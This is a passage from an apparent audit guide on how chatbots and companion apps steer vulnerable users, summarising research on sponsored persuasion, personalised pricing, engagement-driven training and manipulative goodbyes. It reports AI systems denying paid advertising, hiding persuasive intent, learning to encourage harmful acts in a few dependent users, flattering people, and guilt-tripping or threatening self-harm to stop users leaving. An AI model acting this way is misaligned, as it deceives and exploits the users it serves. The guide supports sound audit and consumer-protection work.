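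People's opinions changed when the researchers asked about advertising, and many called the practice manipulative or intrusive. About 18 people had already asked the chatbot about the advertisements or told it to stop. One reported that the chatbot denied being paid to advertise when asked. An assessor should ask any product under review the same question and record the answer.

Tang and colleagues measured what people thought of the chatbot rather than what they bought. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, measured choices. They had 2,012 regular readers of e-books choose a book to receive, and secretly marked a fifth of the catalogue as sponsored:

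| How people chose a book | Picked a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine that ranked sponsored books higher | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide its intention | 40.7% | 9.5% |

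Listing sponsored books first in the chat made little difference compared with the search engine. Most of the effect came from what the chatbot wrote about the books, so an assessor who records only which products appear and in what order would miss it. The labels didn't reduce the effect by a statistically significant amount.

The experiment also shows that steering can occur without measurable harm. The researchers chose the sponsored books at random, so they were no worse than the others on average. When offered a dollar instead of the book, participants whom the chatbot had persuaded kept their books about as often as everyone else. After learning about the sponsorship, roughly 5% more of them took the money. To establish harm in a real product, the assessor would also have to show that the sponsored choice was more expensive or less suitable.

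None of this persuasion required the chatbot to know anyone's mood, and there is limited evidence that knowing it would help. *LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) compared advertisements that AI and human experts wrote for people who scored high in neuroticism, a tendency to worry, or in openness. In a test with 400 people, the AI and human advertisements did about equally well. Because this test compared AI writers with human writers, it can't show whether tailoring an advertisement to a worrier makes it more effective. In a second test with 800 people, the AI advertisements relied on general techniques, such as appeals to authority or to what other people buy, and people preferred them to the human ones 59.1% to 40.9%.

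### AI agents that negotiate prices

Advice from a sponsored chatbot may lead to a worse purchase, and a chatbot that can negotiate could also change the price. Long, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested in *EvoEmo* whether an AI agent gets a better deal by varying its emotional tone. At each turn, their software picked one of seven states, such as anger, sadness or happiness, and told the agent it felt that way. The software tried many patterns of emotion, kept those that saved the most money in the fewest turns, and combined and altered them to make new ones.

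The researchers tested the method on 20 items with every pairing of three models. In all nine pairings, the agents with trained emotional patterns saved more than agents with no emotional instructions or a single fixed emotion. Buyers that stayed angry or disgusted often got better prices than those without emotional instructions, but negative emotions made negotiations more likely to fail.

This is nearly the reverse of what an assessor of chat apps would worry about, because the emotional agent was the buyer. The seller was another AI, and no people took part. The study shows that an optimiser can find emotional tactics that change a price when the other party is a language model. The researchers also describe sellers that invented deadlines and made false claims about demand. A human seller or buyer might respond differently.

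An AI seller may not need to read emotions to charge a distressed user more. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), the best AI sellers started far above their cost and lowered their prices gradually over several rounds. Buyers paid less if they held out, while quick concessions revealed how much they were willing to pay. Someone as tired as Denise might well accept an early offer and pay more, even if the seller never inferred that she was grieving.

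Conversation can also reveal what a buyer would pay. In an experiment in *When Agents Shop for You* (Alavi and Nozari, 2026), an AI agent shopped for headphones on behalf of an invented customer, such as a consultant who travels a lot. The researchers wrote each customer's profile to match one of six spending limits from $50 to $500, but didn't give the agent any figures. Another model read the conversation and estimated the customer's limit. Its estimates rose almost one for one with the real limits and were off by $48 on average. Removing references to the customer's job and lifestyle from the transcript made little difference, because the agent's questions and choices still revealed the limit.

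The shoppers in that experiment were models playing customers, and real people are probably less consistent. Using such an estimate well is also a separate skill from making it. *PrefBench* (2026) had AI sellers negotiate with simulated buyers who had hidden limits, and found that the share of negotiations ending in a deal could greatly overstate how well the sellers had priced. None of these experiments tested AI sellers with distressed people.

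### How a chat app can personalise a price

Personalised pricing means charging people different prices for the same thing according to data about them. A chat app can do this in several ordinary ways without publishing two price lists. It can send one user a 40% discount and another nothing. It can make a timed offer, such as a yearly plan at half price until midnight, to selected users or at selected moments. It can also vary the paywall, so that one user runs out of free messages after 20 and another after 50. The subscription price is the same for both, but the first user has to pay sooner.

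For Denise, the timing of an offer may matter more than the price. If a paywall interrupts her at two in the morning, while she is writing about her husband, she may accept a price she would refuse the next day. The wording of such purchase prompts needs a separate audit.

Prices can differ without being personalised. A company may raise a price for everyone when demand is high, or show customers different prices at random to find out what sells. Neither practice depends on who the customer is.

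### What investigators have found in shops

In July 2024, the FTC ordered several companies that supply pricing tools to explain how they use personal data to set individual prices, a practice it calls surveillance pricing. Its staff's initial findings, published in January 2025, indicated that sellers can frequently use details such as a person's precise location or browser history to target prices (FTC, 2025). MLex's *Wide range of personal data used to set individualized consumer prices* (2025) reports that the signals also include mouse movements and products left in an online shopping cart. In one of the staff's examples, described in texfash's *Data Abuse* (2025), the system profiles a shopper as a new parent and shows them more expensive baby thermometers first.

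That example is hypothetical, and it changes the order of the products rather than their prices. Ferguson, an FTC commissioner who dissented from the early release, noted that the staff themselves saw "much more work to do" on establishing effects on prices. The findings are good evidence of what the tools can do, but they are less reliable as a guide to what shoppers have paid.

The best-known test of actual prices concerned Instacart, a US grocery delivery service. For Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025), three organisations had 437 shoppers in four cities add the same items from the same shop to their baskets at the same time, then stop before paying. The shoppers saw more than one price for 74% of the items. A single product had up to five prices, and the same basket from a Seattle-area Safeway cost from $114.34 to $123.93, according to BGR's *Instacart Ends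 AI Price Experiment After Consumer Reports Investigation*.

Instacart replied that it assigned customers to prices at random and used no personal data. Consumer Reports, one of the three organisations, compared that statement with the company's patents in slides for UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body. Neither the patents nor the test could establish whether prices depended on anything about the customer. The test showed only that people saw different prices. Fortune's *Instacart ends a program that tested how much shoppers would pay* (2025) reports that Instacart ended the programme on 22 December 2025.

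In a subtler example from the slides, every shopper saw the same crackers for $3.99, but the "original" price they were shown was $5.93, $5.99 or $6.69. An app could similarly charge everyone the same amount for a yearly plan while making the saving look bigger to some users.

Neither these investigations nor the chatbot experiments tested whether chat apps set prices by a user's mood, so the lack of a documented case is weak evidence that the practice doesn't exist.

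### What a company could gain

A company might be tempted to charge distressed users more. Suppose that in the earlier group of 1,000 users, the 200 who are distressed would pay up to $30 a month for a companion and the others up to $10. If the company has to charge everyone the same, it does best at $10, which earns $10,000 a month. At $30, only the distressed users would subscribe, and it would earn $6,000.

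Now suppose the company charges $30 to everyone the classifier flags as distressed and $10 to the rest:

| Users | Number | Price | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distressed and flagged | 160 | $30 | $4,800 |
| Not distressed but wrongly flagged | 80 | $30 | $0, because they don't subscribe |
| Distressed but missed | 40 | $10 | $400 |
| Not distressed and not flagged | 720 | $10 | $7,200 |
| Total | 1,000 | | $12,400 |

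The company earns $2,400 more than before, even though it mistakenly priced out 80 people. The 160 distressed users pay $3,200 more in total, and the company loses $800 from the people it wrongly flagged.

Raising the price for a flagged user is profitable only if the user has more than a one in three chance of being distressed, because $30 × ⅓ = $10. In the example, two thirds of the flags are right. With Sehgal and colleagues' classifier, whose flags were right about 34% of the time, a company would roughly break even. If only 10 of the 1,000 users were distressed, the company would lose money. Pricing by distress therefore requires more accuracy than choosing an advertisement, where a wrong guess costs the seller much less.

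The example also assumes that distressed people will pay more, which nobody has shown for chat apps. Denise's loneliness may make the companion worth more to her, but her rent arrears leave her less to spend. A company would probably test different prices and keep the one that earned the most.

### Whether discounts justify the practice

Companies can fairly reply that personalised prices let them offer discounts to people who couldn't otherwise pay. Suppose 700 of the 1,000 users would pay $20 and the other 300 could afford only $8. The best single price is now $20, which earns $14,000 and excludes the poorer users. If the company can identify those 300 and charge them $8, it earns another $2,400, the poorer users get the service, and nobody pays more than before.

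So the same technique hurts distressed users in one example and helps poorer users in the other. The evidence from real markets is also mixed. Alavi and Nozari cite a 2023 study by Dubé and Misra, which found that personalised pricing raised sellers' profits substantially but had ambiguous effects on consumers.

The defence works best when the discount follows a person's ability to pay. A profit-seeking company has more reason to follow willingness to pay, and the two can differ a lot. A well-off user who is about to cancel may get half off, while Denise, who can't imagine giving up her companion, pays full price. A company that mainly wants to help people on low incomes could let them apply for a reduced rate without analysing anyone's grief.

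A company can present a surcharge on distressed users as a discount for everyone else. In the first example, it could advertise a price of $30 and give everyone it hadn't flagged $20 off, and all users would pay what they paid before. An assessor should therefore compare each price with what the company would charge if it had no profiles, using the company's earlier prices or the results of its own tests. Where the law requires a company to disclose personalised pricing, the notice alone wouldn't provide that comparison.

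### Testing prices from outside

The Instacart method transfers fairly well to a chat app. The assessor sets up paired personas, opens the subscription page on all their accounts at the same time and stops before paying. The assessor should record the price, any discount, the crossed-out "original" price, the deadline, the length of the free trial and the number of free messages. They should also keep the accounts open for several weeks, because an app may delay an offer until it has more data on the user.

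Random price tests make this harder. If an app shows new users either $10 or $15 by the toss of a coin, two accounts will see different prices half the time, whatever their owners have disclosed. Prices then have a standard deviation, a measure of spread, of $2.50. To detect an average difference of $1 between two personas, with the same significance level and power as in the advertising audit, the assessor would need:

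n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.842)² × 2.50² ÷ 1² ≈ 99 accounts per persona

Each account counts as only one observation, since an app will probably keep showing it the same price. Testing grief and money trouble separately matters even more here. If grief raises the price and money trouble lowers it, a persona with both could be shown an ordinary price, and the test would miss both effects.

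## Checking what the chatbot is trained to maximise

Auditors check advertisements, recommendations and prices for signs of commercial decisions, but a chatbot can also learn to exploit vulnerable users as a side effect of training. This can happen when a company rewards replies that users like or that keep them talking, and some of those replies earn the reward by harming a small group of users. An assessor therefore needs to find out what the company rewards and what happened to vulnerable users as the chatbot got better at earning the reward.

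### How a reward changes the replies

The process usually has four steps:

1. The company scores replies by what users did next. It might count a thumbs-up, another message within ten minutes or a visit the next day.
2. A second model, called a reward model, learns to predict that score from the conversation and a proposed reply.
3. The company uses the predictions to change what users see. It can have the chatbot write several replies and show only the one with the highest predicted score, or it can train the chatbot to make such replies more likely.
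4. People use the new version, their reactions provide new scores, and the company repeats the process.

The reward model's input includes anything the user has disclosed in the conversation, so the model can learn that different replies keep different people talking. Suppose a user called Denise writes that her flat is too quiet. One possible reply suggests ringing her sister, and another tells her that nobody understands her like her companion does. Suppose the first reply keeps half of all users talking, while the second keeps 90% of lonely users talking but only 40% of everyone else, who find it creepy.

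If 2% of users are lonely, giving everyone the second reply would lower the share who continue from 50% to 41%. Giving it only to the lonely users would raise the share to 50.8%. Training for longer conversations therefore favours a chatbot that can tell which users are lonely.

### What happened when companies rewarded engagement

Chai Research, whose app lets people chat with invented friends, mentors and fictional characters, published an early test of this method. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023), Irvine, Boubert and colleagues started with a small language model trained on novels. They used logs of the app's conversations to train reward models that predicted whether a user would keep talking, or would ask the chatbot to rewrite its reply. The chatbot then wrote four replies to each message, and the app showed the one that a reward model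 scored highest.

To measure retention, the share of users who come back, the researchers split new users into groups of at least 10,000 and followed them for 30 days. The table compares three reward models with having none:

| What the reward model predicted | Average conversation length | Retention on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a rewrite | +3.6% | +24.7% |
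| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes, so a 30% gain could mean that 13% of users were still active instead of 10%. In other tests, conversations became up to 70% longer. The reward model that predicted only whether people would keep talking lengthened conversations most but improved retention least. *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (2024), a study of Microsoft's chatbot Zo, similarly found that users with very long sessions had fewer sessions. An assessor should ask for both conversation length and retention, though neither can establish whether people were better off.

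Later work at Meta confirmed that rewarding engagement increases it in much larger products. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes chatbots on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger that Meta "optimized directly for product engagement metrics". Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch increased engagement in seven-day tests. The largest gains were 8.8% in how regularly people used the chatbots and 19.4% in how much they used them.

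Unlike Chai, Meta trained the chatbot itself instead of only choosing among its replies, and it relied mainly on paid annotators to judge which reply was more engaging, because data on users' behaviour was noisy. A high score from the reward model doesn't guarantee more engagement, since one version scored unusually well but its usage fell by 2.9%.

Another Meta experiment shows that a reward can have unintended effects. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained the Meta AI chatbot to earn heart reactions, partly because users who gave more hearts were more likely to stay. The most heavily trained version received 28% more hearts, but its helpfulness score fell by 16%. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support, and casual chat and companionship, where users seem most likely to share their feelings.

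That version also said goodbye unnecessarily, because people often give a heart to a closing message. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8%. Some companion apps do the reverse and use farewell messages to stop people leaving. This contrast suggests that small differences in the reward can matter a great deal.

None of these companies reported separate results for distressed users. Their tests show that rewarding engagement can increase it, but not that the increase harmed vulnerable users.

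### How training can single out a few users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users played by another language model. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. Some users rewarded the chatbot for encouraging them, while the others rewarded good advice.

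The chatbot learned to encourage users who rewarded encouragement, even when they made up only 2% of users, and continued to advise the rest properly. It identified those users by cues in their background, such as signs that they depended on the chatbot or were easily convinced. The result held when the researchers stopped describing these users as gullible.

Standard tests of toxicity and sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy or their interests) missed the problem, as the model trained with 2% of such users scored about the same as the original. Adding safety examples did little to stop the harmful encouragement, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the data worked better, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. In a booking task, for instance, the chatbot stopped lying that failed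 bookings had succeeded and began talking users out of booking.

The researchers simulated the users who rewarded harm, and real people may not behave like that. Williams and colleagues reply that only a few would have to. The Meta studies confirm that training on real reactions changes how a chatbot behaves, but they did not test whether it learned to treat vulnerable people differently. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that 12 of 15 models used a customer's distress or money trouble to push a company's hidden goal, but these models were given the goal as an instruction and did not learn it from feedback. Learned targeting of a small group has therefore been shown only in simulation.

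An assessor can test whether the chatbot advises dependent users differently by using paired personas that differ only in how much they seem to depend on it. Both might ask whether to cancel dinner with a friend and stay in to chat. A difference in the advice would be a warning sign, but finding none proves little, because the chatbot may respond to cues the assessor didn't think of. The company is better placed to check, since it has the conversations used in training.

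### The flattering GPT-4o update

The clearest case in a real product is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025, and it made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. ChatGPT flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

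OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It called this an early assessment and did not publish a test that isolated the effect of the ratings.

Before release, the update did well in OpenAI's automated tests and in an A/B test, which randomly gives some users the new version and compares them with users of the old one. Some expert testers thought the model seemed slightly off, but none of the release checks tested specifically for sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because the users who tried it liked it. Afterwards, it promised to block releases over problems such as sycophancy even when A/B tests looked good.

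This episode supports the basic mechanism but isn't evidence of targeting. OpenAI described a change in the model's general behaviour and did not report whether distressed users got worse replies than others.

### How sycophantic replies affect people

Experiments since then have tested whether sycophancy harms users and whether they come back for more. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first tested 11 models, including GPT-4o, and found that they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the US. In each, some participants received replies that approved of their behaviour in a conflict, and others received replies that disapproved:

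| Experiment | People | Willingness to repair the relationship | Belief that they were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with warm or machine-like replies | 804 | −28% | +62% |
| Imagined conflict, with replies labelled as human or AI | 801 | −21% | +43% |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | −10% | +25% |

In the first and third experiments, where the researchers compared AI replies directly, sycophancy raised trust by 6% to 9% and people's stated likelihood of returning by 13%. A company that judged the two versions by user feedback would probably choose the sycophantic one.

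The experiments compared approving replies with disapproving ones and had no neutral version, so some of the effect may come from disapproving replies making people more willing to apologise. The researchers also measured what people intended to do, and did not check whether they later repaired the relationship or returned to the chatbot.

In the main study reported in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot, for three weeks. Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day.

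People in the sycophantic group came closer than those in the neutral group to seeking advice from the chatbot as readily as from friends and family, with the gap shrinking by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale. They were also less satisfied with their real social interactions (5.51 compared with 5.70). Both effects are small, about a fifth of a standard deviation, and the groups did not differ significantly in how much time they spent with other people. In an additional study of 1,099 people, a single sycophantic conversation did not make participants blame the other person in a conflict more than a neutral conversation did.

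The chatbots in the three-week study kept no record of earlier conversations, so a companion that stores details about Denise's husband might have a stronger effect. Longer trials that measure loneliness and dependence can test this more directly.

People don't always prefer flattery. In another study by Ibrahim and colleagues, 500 people tried all three chatbots, and only 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) divides sycophancy into uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. Some aspects of perceived sycophancy were associated with lower trust and less intention to use the chatbot, while another was associated with more of both. A company could therefore remove the grovelling that annoys people and keep the warmth that brings them back, without improving the chatbot's advice.

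### What to request from the company

An assessor with legal powers, or with the company's cooperation, should ask for these records:

| Request | What to look for |
|---|---|
| Reward signals and their weights | Whether ratings, session length or return visits count, and how much compared with accuracy and safety |
| Data used to train the reward model | Whether it includes conversations about grief, debt or self-harm |
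| Experiment dashboards | Every measure, the length of each test, and results for versions the company rejected |
| Launch criteria | Which results can block a release, and who can overrule them |
| Results by group | Separate figures for heavy users, distressed users and users who appear to be under 18 |

The assessor should also ask to run the reward model. They can give it one of Denise's messages with two possible replies, one that encourages her to see her sister and one that discourages her, and compare the scores. If the discouraging reply regularly scores higher across a few hundred messages like hers, the company is probably training the chatbot to give harmful replies, whether or not it intends to.

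Producing separate figures for distressed users means identifying them, which is itself emotional profiling. One solution is to ask a sample of users to complete a questionnaire and agree to let the company link their answers to the test results. If the company instead infers which users are distressed, it should keep those labels from the teams that train the chatbot or sell upgrades.

### How an average can hide harm

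Suppose a company tests a new version on 100,000 people and also measures their wellbeing on a scale from 0 to 100. In this invented example, 2% of them are vulnerable:

| Users | Number | Minutes a day, old version | Minutes a day, new version | Change in wellbeing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable | 2,000 | 60 | 120 | −20 points |
| Everyone else | 98,000 | 20 | 21 | +1 point |
| All users | 100,000 | 20.8 | 23.0 | +0.6 points |

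The dashboard would show that use rose by about 10% and wellbeing improved slightly, so the company would have every reason to release the new version. But more than half of the extra minutes came from the 2,000 people it harmed. (They account for 120,000 of the 218,000 extra minutes a day.)

Even an imperfect way of finding these users could show the company that something had gone wrong. The classifier from the earlier examples, with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, would flag 1,600 of the vulnerable users and 9,800 others. Average wellbeing in the flagged group would fall by about 1.9 points. This greatly understates the harm, but the company would still see a drop.

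Small tests can miss less severe harm. A group of 10,000 people, the minimum in Chai's retention test, would include only about 200 vulnerable users. If wellbeing scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, comparing 200 such users on each version would reliably detect only differences of about 5.6 points or more. This assumes the company could identify all these users and that they all answered the survey.

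### Whether companies optimise for long-term value

Companies can reply that exploiting users would be bad business, because people eventually leave a product that makes their lives worse. After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it would "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". Chai's results partly support this argument. Chai kept more users with a reward model designed both to prolong conversations and to avoid replies people wanted rewritten than with one designed only to prolong conversations.

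However, the published tests covered fairly short periods. Nie and colleagues compared versions over seven days, Han and colleagues defined retention as activity 8 to 14 days after a person's first use, and Chai stopped at 30 days. The reason for a return visit is also unclear. Denise may come back because the companion helps her cope, or because she has stopped ringing her sister and has nobody else to talk to.

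To test the claim, a company could keep a randomly chosen group on the old version for six months and compare it with users of the new one. It should ask both groups about loneliness, sleep, spending and contact with other people, and whether they regret their time with the chatbot. The survey has to include people who quit, or the results will cover only those who wanted to stay. If the company is right, a version that earns more reward should also leave distressed and heavy users at least as well off as the old one did.

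The assessor should also ask for examples of versions that the company rejected because they harmed users, even though they increased engagement. If the company has none, engagement and users' interests may never have conflicted, but it would then have little evidence that long-term value affects its decisions.

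## Auditing how companion apps delay goodbyes and sell upgrades

If a company rewards its chatbot for keeping people talking, the effect should be clearest when a user tries to leave. An assessor can audit this fairly easily by sending the same goodbye hundreds of times and reading the replies. Purchase prompts are harder to audit because apps scatter them across many screens and often show them only after the user taps something.

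### Goodbyes in six companion apps

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. They searched three sets of conversations for 60 expressions such as "goodbye" and "gtg". Farewells appeared in 23.2% of 2,650 conversations with the early chatbot Cleverbot, 11.5% of 20,810 with the wellness app Flourish, and 11.8% of 2,198 from an earlier experiment on loneliness. The share passed 50% among the longest conversations, perhaps partly because they have more places for a farewell to appear. Either way, a tactic that depends on a goodbye will reach heavy users most often.

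The researchers then audited six apps: PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.AI, Chai and Flourish. Simulated users sent the goodbyes, although the paper's abstract refers to "real" farewells. GPT-4o wrote the user's side of a casual chat, and after four exchanges the researchers sent a goodbye from a fixed list, such as "I think I'll log off now". They did this 200 times per app, using new accounts or fresh conversations, and two of the researchers classified each reply.

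The researchers classified 59% of PolyBuzz's replies as manipulative, 57% of Talkie's, 31% of Replika's, 26.5% of Character.AI's and 13.5% of Chai's. Flourish had none. An early version of the paper gave an overall share of 43%. The current version gives 37.4%, which matches the total of 374 manipulative replies out of 1,000 from the five apps other than Flourish. Including Flourish would lower the share to 31%, so its exclusion doesn't explain the drop from 43%.

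The table lists the six tactics. The last two columns come from experiments that the researchers ran afterwards:

| Tactic | Example | Share of manipulative replies | Messages users sent after the reply | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggesting the user is leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34.2% | 0.98 | 47.9 |
| Implying that leaving hurts the chatbot | "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 21.1% | 0.93 | 70.0 |
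| Pressing for an answer | "I didn't even get an answer!" | 19.8% | 1.46 | 60.2 |
| Hinting at something the user will miss | "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 15.5% | 3.60 | 43.0 |
| Restraining the user | The character grabs the user's arm | 13.4% | 1.59 | 73.8 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | The character carries on with the conversation | 3.2% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Neutral reply, for comparison | "Goodbye and take care" | – | 0.23 | 45.6 |

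The shares add up to slightly more than 100%, apparently because some replies used two tactics. The neutral reply in the last column was worded more coolly ("Okay. That's all for now").

"You're leaving already?" could simply be polite, since a host might say the same to a departing guest. The two coders almost always agreed, but they had devised the categories themselves, so their agreement doesn't prove that other people would call such a reply manipulative. Even without this category, at least 246 of the 1,000 replies, or about 25%, would still count as manipulative.

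Flourish shows that a companion app can let people leave without pressure. But unlike the other apps, it focuses on wellbeing, belongs to a public benefit corporation and sold no premium extras at the time, so the comparison can't establish that the business model made the difference. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers picked popular characters at random. Users write many of the characters on such apps, and some may have made them clingy on purpose. The company still chooses which characters to promote, so an assessor should record who wrote the character and how the user found it.

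### How people react to a manipulative goodbye

In the first experiment, 1,161 US adults chatted for 15 minutes with "Jessie", a companion the researchers built on GPT-4. Participants had to say goodbye, and Jessie gave a neutral reply or one of five manipulative ones. They could then leave at once or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

All five manipulative replies kept people in the chat longer than the neutral one. The hint that Jessie had one more thing to say worked best. People who received it sent an average of 3.60 more messages and stayed for 98 seconds, compared with 0.23 messages and 16 seconds after the neutral reply. The difference in messages is the source of the paper's widely repeated figure of "up to 14 times" more engagement. An app with millions of users could gain a lot of use this way, but a single delayed goodbye is a very small loss to the user.

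De Freitas and colleagues asked participants how they had felt just after the reply, then tested which feelings could explain the extra engagement. Curiosity explained much of the hint's effect. Anger was associated with more messages and words but not with more time, probably because people wrote back briefly to complain. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained any of the effects.

The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people had replied to a manipulative message. People repeated that they were leaving in 75% of the conversations and answered politely in 43%. After Jessie "grabbed" one participant by the arm, the participant offered to talk again after eight that evening. A company that judged this tactic by session length would count that reply as engagement.

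A second experiment with 1,160 people compared the hint with a neutral reply after either 5 or 15 minutes of chat. The hint worked equally well after both, so it doesn't depend on a long acquaintance. (The three experiments had 3,458 participants in total. The abstract gives 3,300 and calls them nationally representative, but this was true only of the second and third samples.)

None of the participants had a real relationship with Jessie. Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) reports an earlier finding by De Freitas that about half of Replika's users have romantic relationships with their companions. Guilt might well affect those users even though it had no measurable effect on the participants.

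*Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 young adults about their romantic relationships with chatbots, and on chat excerpts from 13 of them. One woman had decided to delete Replika after her exams, but the farewell conversation made her "second-guess everything". When another woman tried to break up with a possessive character on Character.AI, it threatened to kill itself if she left. A user had based the character on a mentally ill figure from a book. The threat left her afraid to try such a relationship again.

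The study also covered general assistants. A man whose companion ran on ChatGPT told it he was tired of studying and asked how it was doing. The reply expressed worry that he would stop talking to it once his life improved, and he immediately asked why it was concerned. Chen and Hiniker recruited people through Reddit, RedNote and Discord, and contacted some who had posted about their relationships, so these accounts can't show how common such episodes are.

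### What the tactics cost the company

De Freitas and colleagues tested whether manipulative goodbyes drive users away, which would give companies a commercial reason to remove them. They showed 1,137 people a short exchange from an invented app and asked what they would do. The arm-grabbing reply and the one about existing solely for the user made people much more likely to say they would stop using the app and warn others about it, and to think its maker deserved to be sued. The reply that pressed for an answer made people more likely to say they would stop using the app and warn others.

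The hint had no significant effect on any of these outcomes, although people rated it as more manipulative than the neutral reply. The tactic that kept people longest was therefore also one of the least risky for the company. Participants judged a single message from an app they had never used, so the experiment can't establish what real customers would do. It does weaken the argument that every manipulative tactic will hurt a company in the market. A company that tracks cancellations would have reason to drop the threats but little reason to drop the hint.

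Recognising a tactic seems to offer some protection. HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026), which summarises the research for a talk by De Freitas, reports that curiosity is less likely to keep people chatting when they sense an intent to manipulate them.

### Whether users recognise manipulation

Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *The Siren Song of LLMs*, tested how well people recognise manipulative design patterns in chatbots, which are messages or interfaces that steer users against their own intentions. They showed eleven pairs of replies to 34 people aged 18 to 29 and asked whether anything felt manipulative or deceptive. Each pair contained one manipulative and one neutral reply to the same request.

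Thirty-one of the 34 noticed simulated romantic or sexual intimacy, and 31 noticed a chatbot promoting particular brands. Only 19 noticed a reply padded to prolong the conversation, and 17 noticed excessive flattery. In the intimacy example, which was unusually blatant, a chatbot playing a Disney princess became sexually explicit with a 14-year-old. Adults might find it much harder to spot manipulation in an ordinary romance with a companion.

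The question prompted participants to look for manipulation, so they would probably notice less of it in everyday use. None of the examples involved a goodbye. Some participants recognised a manipulative reply and still preferred it, because they found the praise comforting or the product links convenient. An assessor who relied on complaints would therefore miss both the tactics users overlook and those they like.

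### An audit of five apps' screens

Companion apps use more than conversation to sell. In *Playing Games with My Heart*, Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) audited the screens of the five companion apps with the largest user bases among those that met their criteria: Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi. Their results describe the apps as of November 2025.

One researcher tested each app in three scripted rounds on a factory-reset phone, recording the screen. In the first round, they signed up and created a character. In the second, they tried every feature available without paying. In the third, they bought some in-app currency, subscribed, tried the paid features and followed the steps to cancel. They also left each app alone for 4 hours and for 25 hours, noted any notifications, then opened it again.

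Other team members watched the recordings and answered a fixed set of questions about each suspicious screen, such as whether it left out necessary information or made one option more prominent than another. They counted a design as manipulative if it altered the user's choices or information for the company's benefit and at the user's expense, whatever the designer had intended. In the second and third rounds, two people reviewed each app separately and then compared their findings.

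| App | Missing or misleading information | Skewed or restricted choices | Other patterns | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replika | 26 | 24 | 13 | 63 |
| Linky | 14 | 20 | 25 | 59 |
| HiWaifu | 14 | 21 | 18 | 53 |
| Paradot | 18 | 13 | 20 | 51 |
| Nomi | 15 | 22 | 13 | 50 |

These totals don't rank the apps by harm, because a small "X" beside a large "subscribe" button counts as one pattern, and a slot-machine game might too. An app with more screens also gives auditors more chances to find patterns.

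The patterns mainly concerned spending. Of those that skewed or restricted users' choices, 15 were on subscription pages and another 20 were in advertisements for subscriptions inside the apps. All five apps were late or unclear in telling users that some features cost money. Replika and Nomi didn't make clear what a subscription included, and only Nomi gave clear instructions for cancelling. Replika's subscription screens show the user's character in the background, and the character expresses pleasure when the user buys things for it.

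The researchers also told each character that they would unsubscribe and delete the app. Nomi's character begged them not to go, while Linky's and Replika's asked them to explain the decision. HiWaifu's made them feel slightly guilty and then walked away. Paradot's sent only a picture of a blank face. With only one message per app, the test can't show how often the characters respond this way.

### How companion apps sell

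An app can have a character create something personal and then charge the user to see it. Paradot notified the researchers that their character was forming memories, but when they tapped to read them, it showed an upgrade offer. Rauh and colleagues didn't report any intimate messages that users had to pay to open. An auditor should look for blurred pictures, locked voice notes and romantic scenes that stop at a paywall, and record how much the user can see before the price appears.

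All five apps use in-app currency, which makes prices harder to judge. Suppose Denise's companion offers her a voice message for 60 coins, and the smallest pack is 100 coins for $1.99. The message seems to cost about $1.19, but she has to spend $1.99. The 40 coins left over are too few for another message, which gives her a reason to buy more. Linky also has games in which users spend currency on randomly drawn cards. An auditor should convert every price into real money, including any coins the user is likely to have left over.

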